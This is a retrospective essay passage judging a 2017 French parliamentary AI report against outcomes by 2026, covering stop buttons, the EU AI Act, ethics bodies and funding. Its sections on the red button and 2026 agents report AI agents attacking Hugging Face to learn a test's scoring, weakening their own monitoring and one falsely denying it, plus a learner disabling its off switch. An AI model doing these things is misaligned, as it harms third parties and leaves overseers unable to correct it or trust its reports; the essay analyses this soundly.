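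### The red button

The rapporteurs wanted every AI system to have an emergency stop, a real or virtual "red button". They credited Google with the idea and noted that a machine that learns might learn to prevent its own interruption.

Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, the lone dissenter of the singularity chapter, did the work in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot might earn 10 points for each box it fetches from outdoors and 6 for each box it sorts indoors. If its operator stops it on half of its trips outdoors to keep it from getting wet, those trips earn 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody meant to teach it that. If it could also disable the button that stops it, it would learn to do so in the same way, because fetching boxes without interruption earns the most points.

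Orseau and Armstrong proposed that machines should learn as though the interruptions had not happened. Some methods already come close, such as Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The program values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the operator then forces a different one, so the interruption doesn't make the earlier action look worse. This is a neat solution for a machine that learns from rewards, but it offers much less assurance about a system that can reason about the people who supervise it.

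De Ganay and Gillot also observed in a footnote that an abrupt stop can itself do serious damage, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the consequences of the malfunction and those of the shutdown. The choice is easy with a robot vacuum cleaner but much harder with a system that runs a large city's electricity supply, an example Chatila gave them.

Chatila thought the red button was a good thing, but that by the time anyone pressed it, it was "already too late". He wanted people to observe the system's state constantly and detect any deviation before it caused trouble. The rapporteurs added that systems should keep logs so that investigators could trace a failure back to the last decisions and the reasons for them.

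At the adoption meeting, Le Déaut insisted that every robot must remain under human control. Gillot replied that this was the red button, and agreed to repeat the point in the conclusion, as he suggested. The printed conclusion omits the point but repeats the claim that imminent superintelligence is pure fantasy.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

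This is close to what Berthier, Ganascia and Kempf had described, though in a civilian setting. METR's finding suggests that the agents were pursuing a good result, with no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. People had chosen the test, the goal and the isolation, and the outcome was a real attack on another company. The main difference is that the French researchers had assumed a system with no understanding of its own situation, whereas these agents reasoned about the test they were in. They also took initiative and explored, both of which Chatila had listed among the things machines could not do.

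By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later it described two more, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

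These two cases pose a problem for both Chatila's remedy and the red button. Constant observation works only if the system doesn't interfere with the observers, and an operator who can no longer observe a system doesn't know when to stop it. The rapporteurs' warning about loss of control has held up, and it was a better guide to 2026 than anything they wrote about the singularity. They also conceded that emergency stops might be hard to implement and that more research was needed, and both remain true.

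## The fifteen proposals and what France and Europe did

The Office did not necessarily inspire the measures that France and Europe adopted after March 2017. The best evidence of its influence is in Villani (2018), the report on a national AI strategy that the prime minister commissioned. In the foreword, Villani, a mathematician and deputy, listed de Ganay and Gillot's work among the "excellent sources" from which his team had started, along with the government's France IA report and studies by the data-protection authority and the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi. Some of his recommendations, such as a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, resemble those of 2017. But his team also heard hundreds of experts, some of whom had probably told the rapporteurs much the same thing a year earlier.

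The verdicts in this table therefore leave causes aside.

| No. | Proposal | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light legal constraints on research, preferably European or international | EU law and a Council of Europe convention largely exempt research | Borne out |
| 2 | Safe, transparent and fair systems; a charter | Several charters; the right to know applies, but the EU postponed the duties on stopping and logging | Partly borne out |
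| 3 | Ethics teaching in specialised degrees | More courses, but no general obligation | Partly borne out |
| 4 | A national institute for AI ethics | A pilot committee in 2019, a permanent one in 2024 | Partly borne out |
| 5 | Ambitious retraining | New training accounts, but no regular retraining for AI | Partly borne out |
| 6 | A larger place for basic and public research | More public money, but private research is far ahead | Partly borne out |
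| 7 | European champions | Mistral AI, well behind the leaders | Partly borne out |
| 8 | Research investment directed to social usefulness | Health, transport and the environment became priorities, but the proposal set no target | Too vague to score |
| 9 | More AI courses and at least one centre of excellence | Four institutes, then nine clusters | Borne out |
| 10 | More national prize competitions | State "grand challenges", mostly funded programmes and not contests | Partly borne out |
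| 11 | More diversity, and more women in AI research | Targets and plans, but little progress | Partly borne out |
| 12 | Computing in schools, including AI | A compulsory course in the lycée since 2019 | Borne out |
| 13 | Campaigns, a trade fair and television to inform and reassure the public | Many events, including a world summit in Paris | Not scored: value judgement |
| 14 | Public education about practical consequences | Local "AI café" discussions, on a modest scale | Partly borne out |
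| 15 | Vigilance about sensational and alarmist uses of AI | No specific regime | Not scored: value judgement |

### Research and the law

The rapporteurs feared that strict national rules would discourage French research. They rejected a broad use of the precautionary principle, by which authorities restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. De Ganay also told the Office that various specialists saw no major gap in the law, and that the law protected people well enough for the time being.

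The EU's AI Act of 2024 fits the first proposal closely. It does not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. Most of its obligations depend on how a system is used. It bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and leaves most other uses largely unregulated. General-purpose models have their own rules, which are strictest for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

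The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, also largely exempts research. Le Déaut nearly predicted it at the adoption meeting, where he complained that the proposals were too national and asked whether it was time for an agreement like the Council's Oviedo Convention on biology and medicine. Gillot was less hopeful about the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act four years later. She said its staff had disappointed the rapporteurs and were less well informed than they were, and de Ganay added that these officials had not even heard of the White House's reports on AI.

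The research exemption makes sense for a university laboratory but is harder to apply to a company that experiments with very capable models. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Act exempts testing before release, except testing "in real world conditions", and has no explicit rule for a test that was meant to be isolated but reached outside systems. The rapporteurs worried about loss of control and wanted to spare research, but did not consider that these concerns might conflict.

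De Ganay's remark about the legal void was about the law as it stood in 2017, so later legislation cannot prove it wrong. The remark holds up fairly well on liability. He listed four existing liability regimes that a court might apply to an accident with a robot, including those for defective products and for damage by animals. In 2025 the Commission dropped its plan for a special directive on AI liability. The EU had already extended its existing rules on defective products to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put this into national law.

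OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), the minutes of the meeting on the second inquiry, records Narassiguin's warning that legal uncertainty over copyright was making artists, companies and users anxious. Developers train generative models on protected works, and it was unclear who owned the models' output. The Office now wanted copyright law reformed.

### Stop buttons, logs and the right to know

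Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems and bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. The safe-state requirement addresses the rapporteurs' worry that an abrupt stop can itself do damage.

Neither article applied to high-risk systems yet in December 2026. The EU had amended the Act to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will cover fewer systems than the red button, which the rapporteurs wanted for every system. Since August 2025, companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary code that accompanies this duty lists loss of control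 as one of them.

De Ganay and Gillot wrote that people should always know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human being. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. This was one of the rapporteurs' most far-sighted ideas, as chatbots were still crude when they proposed it.

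The 2017 report also recommended that the charter be international if possible. The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but neither is binding. By 2024 the Office had counted about ten projects for the global governance of AI, and Sabatou told his colleagues that this was too many.

### Ethics committees and research institutes

The institute in proposal 4 was to lead public debate, coordinate research on explaining algorithms, and get part of its funding from companies. In 2019 the prime minister had the national bioethics committee set up a pilot committee on digital ethics, and a decree of May 2024 created a permanent successor. The pilot committee's members included Chatila, Ganascia and Laurence Devillers, a specialist in human-machine interaction. Devillers had already raised the idea of a national committee on AI ethics with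 the rapporteurs, so researchers may have brought the idea to the government without Parliament's help.

The committee publishes opinions, such as one on chatbots in 2021, but does not coordinate research. In January 2025 the government launched INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, to do technical work. It has no laboratories of its own and brings together existing public bodies, such as the computing institute Inria and the cybersecurity agency. France now has most of what the rapporteurs asked for, split between two bodies and without the corporate funding. The lack of corporate funding is probably an improvement, since few people would trust an ethics institute that depended on the companies it was judging.

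The government did more on centres of excellence than the rapporteurs had asked. They wanted at least one centre, but would have accepted better coordination of existing laboratories instead. In 2019 the state selected four interdisciplinary institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. In May 2024 President Emmanuel Macron announced €400 million for nine clusters, including these four, and a plan to train 100,000 people a year in AI, up from 40,000.

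The management of the strategy was weaker. The rapporteurs had hoped that France IA, the plan the government launched in January 2017, would continue, but the next government abandoned it and took a year to replace it. Villani recommended a coordinator with authority across ministries, but according to OPECST, the coordinator had no real authority and the post was repeatedly vacant.

### Money, talent and foreign dominance

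De Ganay and Gillot wrote that American companies dominated AI research, even basic research, and that Chinese companies might do so in future. They pointed out that China had led in deep learning publications for three years and planned to spend 100 billion yuan over three years on AI-related projects.

The report's forecast of American dominance proved correct. In December 2026, American companies offered the strongest public models, and Chinese companies offered the best models that anyone can download. It is still unclear whether China will one day dominate.

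The report's assessments of individual companies held up less well. It listed nine American firms at the forefront, including IBM, Twitter and Intel, and noted that Intel accounted for 97% of the data-centre servers used for AI. Nvidia, which was not on the list, had become the dominant supplier of AI chips by the time of the second inquiry. The report also described the Chinese search company Baidu's hiring of Andrew Ng, formerly of Google, as emblematic. Ng announced his departure from Baidu the week after the Office's vote.

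The rapporteurs worried about losing French talent too. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told them that almost all graduates of the specialised master's degrees at the École normale supérieure left France at once. Gillot thought the choice was less simple, because a high salary in San Francisco has to cover higher living costs. The rapporteurs also feared that foreign companies would buy French start-ups as soon as they looked viable. This happened to Snips, a start-up with its own box in the report, when the American loudspeaker maker Sonos bought it in 2019.

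The remedy in Proposal 7 was to create European champions on the model of Airbus and, if necessary, to debate the EU's strict competition rules on mergers. The rapporteurs knew that this could fail. Quaero, a Franco-German project meant to provide the basis for European search engines, had ended in 2013 with Google's near-monopoly intact.

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is the closest to such a champion. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing chips. By comparison, about thirty French AI start-ups together raised €98 million between January 2014 and October 2016. By late 2026 Mistral was Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, though the best American and Chinese models were ahead of Mistral's.

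Mistral grew on private capital, some of it from American funds and Nvidia, whereas European governments built up Airbus as a joint industrial project. Mistral's three founders had worked at DeepMind and in Meta's Paris laboratory. The rapporteurs had complained that multinationals were plundering French laboratories, but in this case the multinationals trained the founders of a French competitor. Airbus also shares its market with one main rival of similar size. Mistral is far from that position, so Europe has a champion in AI but is not an equal competitor.

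The rapporteurs gave no budget of their own but quoted an estimate by Bertrand Braunschweig, who directed Inria's centre at Saclay, that France needed about €100 million a year for ten years from public and private sources together. In its 2018 strategy, France promised €1.5 billion by 2022, or roughly €300 million a year. In 2024 a government commission proposed €27 billion over five years, or €5.4 billion a year, which is 54 times Braunschweig's figure. Sabatou doubted that such a sum would materialise.

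These promises and proposals do not show what the state actually spent. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, examined the strategy in April 2023. According to OPECST, the auditors found the results insufficient and concluded that France had continued to fall behind since 2018, the *décrochage* the rapporteurs had warned of. The Global AI Index, compiled by the British news company Tortoise Media, is more favourable, with France rising from thirteenth place in 2023 to fifth in 2024, though such rankings depend heavily on what their compilers choose to count.

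Computing power is easier to compare. In late 2024 the public supercomputer Jean-Zay was due to have 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 of them. Braunschweig's estimate may have been reasonable for a research programme in 2017, but it was far too low for a country that wanted to train leading models.

### Workers, pupils and women in research

Under proposal 5, employers would send staff on courses during working hours, perhaps every five years. A 2018 law gave workers training accounts in euros, which they can spend on courses they choose. This makes retraining easier for people who seek it, but does not establish retraining at regular intervals. In 2024 the Office was still asking for ambitious retraining programmes.

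The rapporteurs disagreed about how to pay for social protection if machines replaced workers. France finances much of it through contributions on wages, so Gillot suggested studying contributions on "autonomous agents" that took over human jobs. De Ganay replied that companies already pay VAT and corporation tax, and that a special levy would discourage innovation. Gillot did not support the robot tax that Benoît Hamon, her party's presidential candidate, was proposing. Le Déaut asked where robots end and other machines begin. Software makes this question harder to answer, because one program can do part of the work of thousands of people without replacing any particular one. France has introduced no such levy. Gillot's worry remains reasonable, but a government could address it by taxing profits or consumption without having to define a robot.

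The teaching of computing in schools changed more. In 2017 most computing courses were optional. Since 2019, all pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée have taken a course in digital science, and those who want more can choose computing as a main subject.

Girls make up less than a fifth of the final-year pupils in that subject, although Villani had set a target of 40% women among students in digital fields. When the Office discussed proposal 11, Bruno Sido said he was not aware of any sexism in science. The senator Fabienne Keller answered with a remark by her old physics teacher, that the number of women in science is a product of factors that are all smaller than one. If girls are 30% less likely than boys to take each of three successive steps, from school to higher education to research, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 women for every 100 men. A measure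 aimed only at research comes after most of the loss, so what happens in schools probably matters more.

### Reassuring the public

De Ganay and Gillot based proposals 13 and 15 on their judgement that the public was too afraid of AI. In proposal 13, they wanted campaigns to explain that AI is mainly beneficial, that its risks can be controlled, and that it complements people without competing with them.

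There was a case for public education. In a January 2017 poll for the data-protection authority, 83% of French respondents had heard of algorithms, but more than half did not know exactly what they were, and trust rose with knowledge. People who understand a technology can also ask better questions about it. But the poll does not show that knowledge causes trust, since people who like technology may learn more about it. A more serious objection is that the campaign would have taught the public a conclusion as well as the facts, and part of that conclusion was wrong, because machines do compete with people at some tasks. The rapporteurs also wanted technology companies to share the cost, and these companies had an interest in reassuring their customers.

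In Proposal 15, the rapporteurs suggested that the advertising industry's self-regulatory body check claims about AI and that companies follow a non-binding charter. This is sensible, because a company that calls an ordinary program "intelligent" misleads its customers. The rapporteurs also wanted journalism schools to teach students to present AI in a balanced way, and insisted on respect for free expression.

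The word "alarmist" is a problem because using it requires knowing how much alarm is justified. In 2017 the rapporteurs would probably have called a story like the attack on Hugging Face alarmist. A rule against false claims would have been safer, since it would apply equally to exaggerated fears and promises.

### What became of the follow-up

The rapporteurs wanted follow-up work in 2017 and 2018, including pressure on the government to adopt their proposals. Gillot left the Senate in the autumn of 2017, and no general inquiry followed until 2023. The Office did examine particular uses, holding a hearing in November 2017 on the algorithm that allocated university places and studying health data and facial recognition in 2019. This work was useful, but only the hearing fell within the two years, so the request was partly met.

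The eighteen recommendations of 2024 differ from the fifteen of 2017 mainly in their concern with sovereignty. De Ganay and Gillot had wanted European champions. Sabatou and colleagues feared that France would become a "digital colony", and called for a French or European industry that made everything from chips to applications. Sabatou told the Office that a good AI at home was better than a very good one abroad. They also wanted France to control data from French-speaking cultures and to defend its interests in the committees that write technical standards.

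Five recommendations concerned the world summit that France was to host in February 2025. One was to put AI governance under the United Nations alone. Another was to broaden the agenda beyond risk, which had been the sole focus of the first summit, held in Britain in 2023. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but the other international projects continue.

The new list kept the proposals on public education and retraining but dropped those on women in research and alarmist portrayals of AI. The final recommendation was for the Office itself to evaluate the government's AI policy regularly, much as de Ganay and Gillot had asked in 2017.
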